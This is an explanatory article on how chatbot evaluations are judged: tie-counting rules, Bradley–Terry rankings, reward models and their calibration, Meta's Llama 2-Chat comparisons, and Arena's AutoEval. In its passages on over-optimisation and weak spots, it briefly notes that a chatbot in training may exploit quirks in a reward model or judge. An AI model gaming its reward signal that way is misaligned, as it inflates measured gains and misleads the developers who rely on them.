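# Judging aligned chatbots with human-calibrated and third-party models, and how the choice of judge changes the measured gain

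## How a judge turns chatbot answers into a measured gain

A chatbot is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, that developers have trained further to answer requests. Part of this further training, usually called alignment, pushes the model toward answers that people prefer, and developers then want to know whether it worked. They can check answers to arithmetic or multiple-choice questions against an answer key. There is no key for a wedding toast or advice on a lease, so a person or another model has to read the answers and say which is better.

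The *judge* of a chatbot's answers may be a person, a general language model prompted to grade them, or a *reward model*, which developers train on human comparisons to give each answer a score. When developers announce that a new chatbot "wins 60% of the time" against the old one, they are reporting a count of one judge's verdicts, and the percentage depends on both the choice of judge and the rule for counting.

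### From one prompt to a win rate

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began collecting votes on chatbots in April 2023, uses the simplest form of the procedure. A visitor types any request, and two models answer side by side, with their names hidden until the visitor votes for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The designers asked for comparisons instead of grades because a large and changing crowd is unlikely to apply one grading scale consistently. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site's public log, which runs to August 2024 and holds 1.8 million votes.

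To test a new model, a developer usually draws up a list of prompts in advance and collects one answer to each from the *candidate* (the chatbot under assessment) and one from the *baseline* (the chatbot it has to beat). The judge can read the two answers together and pick one, or score each alone, in which case the higher score wins. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of language models as judges, call these methods pairwise and point-wise judgment. They also describe a common precaution for when the judge reads both answers together, since language-model judges can favour an answer for its place in the prompt. The developer asks for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers, and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

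Say the judge has now compared 100 pairs, and the candidate has won 40, tied 30 and lost 30. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, and the ties make that ambiguous:

- If a tie counts as no win for either side, the win rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- If a tie counts as half a win for each side, it is 40 plus 15 out of 100, or 55%.
- If ties drop out altogether, it is 40 out of the 70 decisive comparisons, or 57%.

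All of these rules are in current use. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on a voting arena for agents that operate computers, counts a tie as half a win for each side. Bakshi and colleagues exclude ties from their main analysis. The 40% figure, which counts ties as wins for neither side, is probably the easiest to misread. With 30 ties in 100, break-even under that rule is 35%, so the candidate won more often than the baseline, but anyone who takes 50% as break-even will conclude that it lost.

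When a judge sees each pair in both orders, its two verdicts can disagree. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards these pairs and leaves them out of the denominator. If 20 of the 30 ties above came from these disagreements, this rule would give 40 out of 80, or 50%.

A *measured gain* is the improvement that a judge reports, as distinct from the improvement that the reference judgment (usually people's) would show. One way to state it is to run the chatbot against the same baseline before and after training and subtract. Suppose the earlier version won 30, tied 30 and lost 40:

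| Treatment of ties | Win rate before training | Win rate after training | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No win for either side | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Half a win each | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Dropped | 43% | 57% | 14 points |

The rule for counting ties can also produce a measured gain when the chatbot has not improved. Suppose a chatbot has 20 wins, 60 ties and 20 losses against its baseline. Retraining makes its answers more distinctive but no better, and the judge now returns 35 wins, 30 ties and 35 losses. The chatbot still wins as often as it loses, so its win rate stays at 50% if each tie counts as half a win or ties are left out. If ties count as non-wins, the win rate rises from 20% to 35%.

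This matters because ties are often common, and their number depends on how the judge works. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language-model judge tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it scored each answer separately, and on 3.9% of the same pairs when it compared the answers directly. Among human voters on Chatbot Arena, Bakshi and colleagues counted ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model, the kind of comparison that tests whether an update helped.

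### From many verdicts to one ranking

Head-to-head win rates become unwieldy once there are many chatbots. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and some of those pairs will have few verdicts or none. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It gives each competitor a single positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

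P(A beats B) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)),

where s_A and s_B are the natural logarithms of the strengths, and serve as the scores on a leaderboard. Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so analysts pin one model at zero and measure the rest from there.

The model can estimate how two chatbots compare even if no judge ever saw them together. Suppose A beats B in the ratio 4 to 3 (the 57% of the example above) and B beats C in the ratio 3 to 2. Multiplying the odds gives A over C at 2 to 1, or 67%. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 0.69. Real verdicts are never this consistent, so a program finds the scores that make all the verdicts together most probable, then ranks the chatbots by score. Chiang and colleagues adopted this method in place of Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because it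 gave better statistical estimates.

The calculation needs a connected record, in which every model links to every other through some chain of opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, adds that the comparisons must be sampled without bias. Ties are again a problem, because the formula covers only wins and losses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Arena counted each tie as half a win. Older models by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson give a tie its own probability, which grows as two scores approach each other. With a single setting for all pairs, both missed the Arena tie data by more than 10%, so Ameli and colleagues had to let the tendency to tie vary by pair.

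Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption. Single scores cannot represent circular preferences, where voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also seem to be inaccurate for closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 has a large version with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. In the votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied, the large version won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the small one, but the two models' results against shared opponents predicted only 60.3%. The researchers' explanation is that near-copies differ in few details, so voters who see a difference tend to see the same one.

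In votes from 2023 and 2024, the log-odds of one dated version of a model beating another were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicted, which would turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The multiplier falls to 1.19 if ties count as half wins. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction, but the interval for versions of one model just includes no effect. If the finding holds, a developer who uses the leaderboard to estimate a new version's gain will tend to understate how often it beats the old one in direct comparisons.

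### The kinds of judge

Most reward models use the same formula, but they compare individual answers instead of whole chatbots. Training raises the score of the answer that people chose above the score of the one they rejected, so a reward model is a judge fitted to human verdicts. A prompted language model is not fitted to the labels at issue, and human judges don't need to be. The prices below are for 2026 and come from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this kind of training.

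| Judge | Fitted to | Cost | Relation to the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human comparisons of answers | Labels up front (about $500,000 for a smaller contract), then one model run per answer | Often close: it may have supplied the training signal |
| Prompted language model | General text and its maker's own training, then a grading prompt | Under $0.01 per judgment | Outsider, or a model from the same maker or lineage |
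| People | Nothing, apart from any written instructions | From about $1 to over $10 per comparison | Usually outsiders, though the same raters may have labelled the training data |

At these prices, a test with 10,000 comparisons costs at least $10,000 with paid raters and less than $100 with a language model, which largely explains why automatic judges make most of the comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The distinction matters because averaging over many comparisons reduces noise but not bias.

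### What "calibrated" can mean

Researchers call a judge "calibrated" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, the judge gives higher scores to answers that people rate higher, typically because someone fitted it to human labels. In the second, the calibration applies to an estimate. An analyst takes a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled (a *calibration set*), works out how the judge errs, and adjusts the win rate accordingly.

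A judge calibrated to track human ratings can still give a wrong win rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers the candidate, and that this equals how often people prefer it only in special cases, such as when the judge makes no errors. A judge still makes some errors after developers tune it to match human labels.

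A *human-calibrated judge* is an automatic judge that has been fitted to human labels, or corrected with them, on the kind of comparison it is used for. A *third-party judge* is a general language model from outside the candidate's training pipeline that works from a prompt and has not been fitted to those labels.

Researchers mostly use a few simple statistics to measure how closely a judge matches people. Percentage *agreement* is the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same verdict. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for chance by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus chance agreement. If two judges each pick the candidate 70% of the time, their verdicts would match on 58% of pairs by chance, so an agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.52. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a test of methods for reducing judge bias, reports both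 figures. *Rank correlation* compares the order in which two judges rank whole chatbots, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

Agreement and kappa measure how well a judge's individual verdicts match people's, while rank correlation measures how well its ranking of chatbots matches theirs. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A judge can get many individual pairs wrong and still rank twenty chatbots correctly if its mistakes affect them all equally. It can also agree with people on nearly every pair but misplace one chatbot in the ranking if most of its few mistakes involve that chatbot's answers.

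### Errors that depend on the answers

The main difficulty in measuring a gain with a judge is that the judge's errors may depend on which system it is judging. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for a judge that marks each answer as acceptable or not. The old system gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2 points. The judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones. If these rates hold for both systems, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. If the judge instead accepts only 87% of the new system's good answers, it reports a loss of 0.25 points.

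Training can easily create a difference of three percentage points in a judge's accuracy. It changes the length, layout and tone of answers, and judges may respond to these features for reasons that have little to do with quality. This can raise or lower the measured gain. For example, a judge that favors long answers will credit a candidate that has only learned to write more. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats such tendencies as properties of the judge, which an analyst should estimate together with the quality of the chatbots. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines instead take the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes. Adding prompts does not correct the bias. In Schultzberg's example, a larger test would only make the developer more certain of the measured loss of 0.25 points.

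## Llama 2-Chat measured by its own reward model, by GPT-4 and by people

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's ChatGPT using three judges: the reward models that Meta had used in training, OpenAI's GPT-4, and human raters. The reward models gave Llama 2-Chat the largest lead. GPT-4 gave it a smaller one, with a win rate of more than 60%, and people found the two chatbots about equal. These models are long out of date, but Meta described its procedures in enough detail to show how much of the disagreement could come from something other than the judge.

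### Why Meta compared versions with its reward models

Meta trained the chatbot first on example answers written by annotators, then in five rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelled V1 to V5. In this method, a reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To fit the reward models, Meta had annotators write prompts, choose between two answers from different versions of the chatbot, and mark how much better their choice was. They made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta fitted separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict, as when a refusal is safe but unhelpful.

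Each round produced several variants of the chatbot. To choose the best, Meta first compared their scores from its latest reward models, which was cheaper and faster than asking people, and saved human evaluation for the major versions. The reward models were therefore both the target of training and the measure of its success, which risks over-optimisation. Touvron and colleagues cited Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, and ran several checks.

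### How Meta checked the reward models

In the most direct check of the reward models, Touvron and colleagues at Meta had three annotators rate the quality of each answer to a set of helpfulness and safety test prompts on a 7-point scale, then plotted the average reward score at each rating. They judged the models well calibrated overall and concluded that they could use the score of a single answer to measure its quality, even though they had trained the models only to rank pairs of answers.

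A reward model can pass this check and still give the wrong win rate against ChatGPT, for example by adding a small bonus for phrasing that Llama 2-Chat picked up in training. Ruling this out would require separate plots for each chatbot, which Meta did not report.

Meta also scored the chatbot with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public preference datasets. If Llama 2-Chat had learned to exploit quirks of the in-house reward models, its in-house scores should have kept rising while its general score stalled. The researchers saw no such divergence and suggested that the repeated updates during training might have helped to prevent it. This is some reassurance, but the general model was not a fully independent check, because the in-house models were also trained partly on public preference data. A quirk common to those datasets could have raised both scores.

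As a last check, Meta included answers from both the new version and the previous one in the next batch of human comparisons, so people judged each update with no extra annotation.

Meta also tested how often the judges picked the answer that annotators had chosen, using comparisons kept out of training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model was right 63.2% of the time and GPT-4 58.6%. On the safety comparisons, the safety reward model was right 64.5% of the time and GPT-4 58.1%. Accuracy depended heavily on how different the answers were. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where annotators had marked their choice "significantly better", but on only 54.7% where they had marked it "negligibly better" or were unsure.

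These numbers matter more for choosing between versions of Llama 2-Chat than for comparing it with ChatGPT. The reward models had an advantage over GPT-4 because their training labels and the test labels came from annotators following the same guidelines, and the test pairs came from Meta's own model variants. Even choosing between versions got harder as training went on, because the share of near-equal pairs rose sharply in the later batches and the reward models did little better than chance on those pairs.

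### The three results

Both kinds of automatic judge used the same prompts, 1,586 for safety and 584 for helpfulness. Under the reward models, Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT was above 50% on both after the third round of reinforcement learning, though Touvron and colleagues did not state a final percentage in their text. They acknowledged that this judge could favour their own chatbot, so they repeated the comparison with GPT-4, randomly swapping the order of the two answers. Llama 2-Chat's margin was smaller under GPT-4, as they had expected, but the last version's win rate was still above 60%.

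Meta collected new prompts for the human study and used about 4,170 of them to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. Somewhat over half were multi-turn conversations. To avoid favouring either model, annotators built these conversations in four ways: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2-Chat, with the two alternating, or by keeping the better answer at each turn. Three raters saw each pair of final answers in random order and judged which was better ("helpful while also being safe and honest") on a 7-point scale with "About the same" in the middle.

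| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 safety, 584 helpfulness | Above 50% on both after the third round |
| GPT-4 | The same | More than 60% for the last version |
| People | About 4,170 on helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses (70-billion-parameter version) |

### How much of the gap comes from the judge

Most of the drop from more than 60% to 36% comes from how ties are counted. In the paper's summary chart of GPT-4's verdicts, Meta excluded ties by dividing wins by wins plus losses. Calculated the same way, the human result is 36 out of 67.5, or 53%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52%. If Meta also excluded ties from the comparison that produced the 60% figure, the gap between GPT-4 and people is about 7 points or a little more.

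Chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the 53% win rate from people and the 60% from GPT-4. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points for GPT-4's figure, which comes from 584 prompts, and about 2 points for the human figure. Random mistakes by GPT-4 can't explain the gap either, because they pull a win rate toward 50%. If people prefer Llama 2-Chat in 53 of 100 pairs and a judge reverses 30% of their verdicts at random, the win rate falls to about 51%. For it to rise to 60%, either GPT-4's mistakes must favor Llama 2-Chat or the two tests must differ in some other way.

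The automatic judges and the human raters worked from separate sets of prompts. Llama 2-Chat may have done better on the 584 helpfulness prompts given to the automatic judges, but Meta did not publish human verdicts on them. It is also unclear whether GPT-4's figure can be compared with the human one, because Meta gave a single "more than 60%" for a comparison that covered both safety and helpfulness.

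Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT also depended heavily on ChatGPT's system prompt, a block of standing instructions. In the main human study, Meta gave ChatGPT the prompt written for Llama 2-Chat, which asks for helpful, honest and safe answers. When Meta repeated the study without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44% overall, and from 36% to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. Meta used the lower overall figure as its headline. People judged both versions of the study, yet the overall result changed by 8 points, about as much as the gap between people's and GPT-4's judgments. Meta described the system prompts for the human study but not for the automatic comparisons, so a difference in set-up could account for much of that gap.

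### Whether GPT-4 was neutral

Meta wrote that GPT-4, a third-party judge, "should be more neutral" than the reward models. The argument is that GPT-4 had not learned Meta's guidelines, so it avoided one problem with the reward models. They had learned the guidelines from annotators' choices, and Meta had then trained Llama 2-Chat to score well on those models. ChatGPT had no such training, so it could lose points for departing from Meta's conventions even when its answers were equally good.

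GPT-4 was a third party only in relation to Llama 2-Chat. OpenAI made both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and a judge may show family preference, a tendency to favour models from its own maker. That would have lowered Llama 2-Chat's win rate under GPT-4, but the win rate was instead higher under GPT-4 than under human judges. Family preference could still have been present if easier prompts or a bias towards Llama 2-Chat's style outweighed it. Meta reasonably guessed that GPT-4 would be "more neutral" but did not test this.

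A preference for long answers is one possible explanation. Meta found no trend in the win rate with word count in the human study, but it counted the words of the prompt and the answers together, so the analysis can't show whether the longer answer tended to win. The analysis also covered only human verdicts, so it has no bearing on GPT-4's.

### The limits of the human study

Touvron and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard, but their raters often disagreed. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and counts neighbouring points on a scale as partial agreement. A value of 1 means full agreement. On helpfulness, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which chatbots the raters were comparing. The comparison with ChatGPT fell toward the lower end, as one would expect when two chatbots are nearly equal. In earlier trials, using five raters per pair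 instead of three did not significantly change the results or the agreement.

The researchers listed four limits of their own:

- About 4,000 prompts is a large set for research, but it doesn't cover the range of real use.
- The set had no prompts on coding or reasoning.
- Raters judged only the last answer of a conversation, not the experience of completing a task over several turns.
- Human judgment is subjective and noisy, so other prompts or other instructions could give another result.

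The lack of coding prompts probably helped Llama 2-Chat most. The underlying Llama 2 model solved 29.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, solved 48.1%. The paper is inconsistent about whether it left out reasoning prompts, because its table of sample prompts includes an arithmetic question under the heading "Reasoning".

Results also varied by type of request, with ChatGPT doing better on language assistance and Llama 2-Chat on factual questions. The researchers found that for some factual questions, both answers were correct and raters had preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. They warned against treating the factual-question result as a measure of how often either chatbot makes things up.

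Meta ran a separate human study of safety, with about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Three raters marked each answer on a 5-point scale, and Meta counted it as a violation if at least two of them gave it one of the two lowest marks. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than that of the other chatbots, including ChatGPT. Raters agreed much more in this study, with AC2 between 0.70 and 0.95, but Touvron and colleagues conceded that the raters' content standards were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat. The violation rate is also a poor measure of overall quality. Falcon, an open chatbot that tended to answer in a sentence or two, had a rate of 3.88% against 4.45% for the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its answers were generally less helpful.

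### Later comparisons of the same two chatbots

*llama we doing this again*, a commentary on the paper from the forum LessWrong, relied on the human result rather than the model-judged results, which it called too good to fit with other benchmarks. It described the human result as a "virtual tie" with GPT-3.5 and treated even that as an upper bound on Llama 2's plausible performance.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) lists both chatbots' scores on two public tests that use GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval measures how often a chatbot beats an older OpenAI model on 805 single requests, while in MT-Bench GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10 over two turns. AlpacaEval 2.0 later replaced both the judge and the baseline with the newer GPT-4 turbo, and *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) gives both chatbots' results on it. Results from human votes appear in a copy of Chatbot Arena's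 table of 16 November 2023, hosted by Hugging Face (2023).

| Test | Judge | Llama 2-Chat 70B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 92.7% | 89.4% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 6.86 | 7.94 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 turbo | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 1065 | 1103 |

GPT-4 put Llama 2-Chat ahead on AlpacaEval and clearly behind on MT-Bench, so the result does not depend on the judge alone. The difference is probably due in part to the prompts, since MT-Bench includes mathematics, coding and reasoning, while AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests for general help, closer to Meta's own prompt set. Answer length may also have mattered. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) lists length among the factors it did not control for. Llama 2-Chat's small lead disappeared in AlpacaEval 2.0, which changed both the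 judge and the baseline, so it is unclear which change removed the lead.

The Arena scores use the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Llama 2-Chat's deficit of 38 points corresponds to a win rate of about 45%, counting ties as half wins. Its win rate with Meta's raters was 52% by the same rule. Some of this difference may come from GPT-3.5-turbo, since OpenAI updated it during 2023 and the table does not specify a version. The prompts may also have contributed, since Arena visitors could ask for anything, including code. Their votes fit the commentary's view that Meta's human study set an upper bound.

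## Reward models fitted to human preferences as judges

Meta's reward models were trained on more than a million human choices, yet they gave Llama 2-Chat a bigger lead over ChatGPT than people did. A judge fitted to human labels learns to predict which of two answers similar raters would prefer on similar prompts. Its predictions may be less accurate in a comparison of two chatbots if the raters or prompts differ from those in its training data.

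### How developers fit a reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered its labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The researchers threw out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and counted all the others equally. Each remaining record contained a conversation, a chosen reply and a rejected reply.

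The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces one number instead of the next word. Training repeats four steps over the records:

1. The model scores the chosen answer, then scores the rejected answer to the same prompt.
2. The program subtracts the second score from the first to get a difference, Δ.
3. It turns Δ into a predicted chance that a person would pick the chosen answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, written as the sigmoid function σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).
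4. It calculates the loss, −log σ(Δ), and adjusts the model slightly to make that loss smaller.

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a 69% predicted chance that the chosen answer is preferred and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so it would be more than twice as large after the swap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

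Once trained, a reward model scores one answer at a time, which makes it efficient for comparing many chatbots. With 50 chatbots and 1,000 prompts, 50,000 scores cover all 1,225 pairings, while a judge that compares answers in pairs would need over a million comparisons. Scoring each answer separately also rules out position bias.

### From score differences to a win rate

The sigmoid also works in the other direction, as a conversion table. Bai and colleagues equate one unit of score difference with about 174 points on the Elo scale:

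| Score difference | Predicted chance of winning | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 348 |

An analyst can convert a reward model's scores into a win rate in more than one way, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose the candidate scores 0.2 higher than the baseline on two prompts and 3 lower on a third. If the analyst counts each higher score as a win, the candidate wins 67% of the time. If the analyst averages the predicted chances that people would prefer the candidate on each prompt (55%, 55% and 5%), the win rate is 38%. If the analyst averages the score differences and converts that average into a chance, it is 30%. Only the average of the predicted chances estimates how often people would pick the candidate, and only if those predictions are accurate.

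### Calibration curves

To check the predicted chances, an analyst takes labelled pairs that the model did not train on and groups them by score difference. The analyst then plots how often people picked the higher-scored answer in each group against the score difference. For a perfectly calibrated model, this *calibration curve* would follow the sigmoid. Among pairs with a difference of about 1, people should have picked the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. A share of 65% would mean that the model is overconfident, and 80% that it is underconfident.

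Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use the expected calibration error, a standard measure of the average distance between the predicted chance and the observed share, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose 500 pairs have a predicted chance of 60% and an observed share of 58%, another 300 have 75% and 70%, and the last 200 have 90% and 80%. The error is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.5 percentage points.

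At Anthropic, the reward models trained only on helpfulness labels followed the sigmoid very closely, while those also trained on harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues concluded that they could trust the scores to predict human choices, but only for answers like those in the training data, people like their crowdworkers, and scores within the range they had checked.

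As with Meta's check of its reward models, a good overall calibration curve can hide a bias against one chatbot. For example, where the model predicts a 73% chance that people will pick the higher-scored answer, they might do so 73% of the time on average, but 83% when chatbot A has the higher score and 63% when chatbot B does. The model would then underestimate A's chances against B by 10 points in both cases.

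### Why scores may not mean the same across prompts

Like leaderboard scores, reward scores matter only relative to each other, and training compares them only between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model added 10 to the score of every answer about leases and nothing to any wedding toast, its predicted preference probabilities and its loss would stay the same. A score of 11 for lease advice and 2 for a toast therefore wouldn't show which answer was better. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a proof and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

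When two chatbots answer the same prompts, the offset cancels out. It is a problem if a developer compares average scores on two different sets of prompts, such as last month's user requests and this month's. It also matters if the developer counts answers above a fixed score as "good", since the cut-off could be strict on one topic and lax on another.

*InfAlign* (2024) gives some evidence that scores do vary in this way. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. The paper defines a score as calibrated if it matches the answer's rank among the 100. On most prompts the scores did not match the ranks, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt. Ten prompts is a small sample, and this standard is stricter than the calibration curve's, since a model can predict human choices well without its scores matching ranks.

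### Arena's AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model in place of its voters to judge new chatbots. AutoEval gives a chatbot a provisional score in under an hour, while collecting enough votes normally takes days.

Arena trained the text version on millions of comparisons from its live site. The company then calculates a leaderboard score in four steps:

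1. Arena samples real prompts from the live site, each with an answer that another chatbot gave there.
2. The new chatbot answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a "soft" vote. With a difference of 0.8, the new chatbot would get 0.69 of a win and its opponent 0.31.
4. Arena combines these soft votes with the human votes for other chatbots and applies its usual ranking method.

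The site marks the score as "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score all the chatbots released after that date. The rank correlation between these scores and those from live votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error. Arena also compared pairs drawn from more than 40 chatbots. AutoEval picked the better one more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. When the gap was within 5 points, even live votes could not show which chatbot was better.

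These are small gaps. On the Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of decisive votes.

The correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the judge can reliably order chatbots of similar quality. A judge that ranked 40 chatbots correctly except for swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on would still have a rank correlation of 0.996. A developer checking whether an update helped is usually comparing versions that are close in quality, so the results broken down by the size of the quality gap are more useful.

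Arena reports that its reward model predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than leading prompted judges such as Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The company suggests that prompted judges struggle when neither answer is clearly better in every respect, which it says happens because many of its prompts are hard and many of the answers are strong. It does not give the accuracies or say whether the 8–10% is a difference in percentage points.

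Arena built the reward model, collected the votes and ran the test that produced these figures, and its announcement cites no outside check. One strength of the test is that the chatbots were newer than the training data. The prompts may also have differed from those in the training data. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), on 12 May the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and these chats had longer and harder prompts, with more coding. If the live scores in the test included those votes, AutoEval handled some change in prompts as well as in chatbots.

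Still, the test covered only the first three months after the cut-off, and Arena lists several reasons why a reward model may go out of date. Users' idea of a good answer changes, so training has to balance many old votes against recent ones. Chatbots keep improving, so obvious failures become rarer and differences subtler. Ties are ambiguous because a voter may have found both answers good or both bad, and a model trained only on wins and losses misses this information. In long conversations, it's hard to tell which turn decided the vote. For code, the model has to weigh correctness, technical quality, how the result looks and what it is like to use.

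### Preference Proxy Evaluations

AutoEval uses a reward model to rank chatbots, but most developers build reward models to train them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, wanted to know which test scores predict that a reward model will produce a chatbot people like. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations from two sets of data:

- The first set has 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 leading chatbots. They come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages.
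- The second has 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same chatbot, some right and some wrong.

The researchers then used each of nine well-known reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers trained the copies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which requires no further scoring. Only the reward model differed between copies. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models.

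The best copy scored 1216 and the original chatbot 1178, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55% for the copy. Four of the nine copies scored below the original, but by less than the margins of error. Using a popular reward model therefore did not guarantee an improvement that people would notice.

Accuracy on single human votes best predicted how well the chatbot copy trained with a reward model would do, with a correlation of 0.77. How well the reward model ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no relation to the result. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy is more detailed because it is measured on each pair of answers, while a ranking combines many pairs. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories were a better predictor than its average score, perhaps because a chatbot in training can exploit any weak spot.

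The tables in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the researchers' online summary, show how far apart accuracy and ranking can be. These results are for hard prompts:

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | Length baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 |
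| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model mispredicted more than 40% of votes but still ranked the chatbots almost as well as GPT-4o. The length baseline, which judging by its name prefers longer answers, predicted more votes correctly than the Skywork model but ranked the chatbots badly. This is probably because the Skywork model's mistakes were mostly noise, while the length baseline's were mostly bias.

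The best prompted judges in this 2024 test predicted votes better than any of the reward models did. Arena reported the opposite in 2026. One difference is that the 2024 test used general-purpose reward models from various developers, whereas Arena fitted its own to votes from the site where it uses them.

Frick and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with one better and one worse answer. Among the nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that people rated lower, so a developer who picked the top scorer could have ended up with a worse chatbot than one who picked a lower-ranked model.

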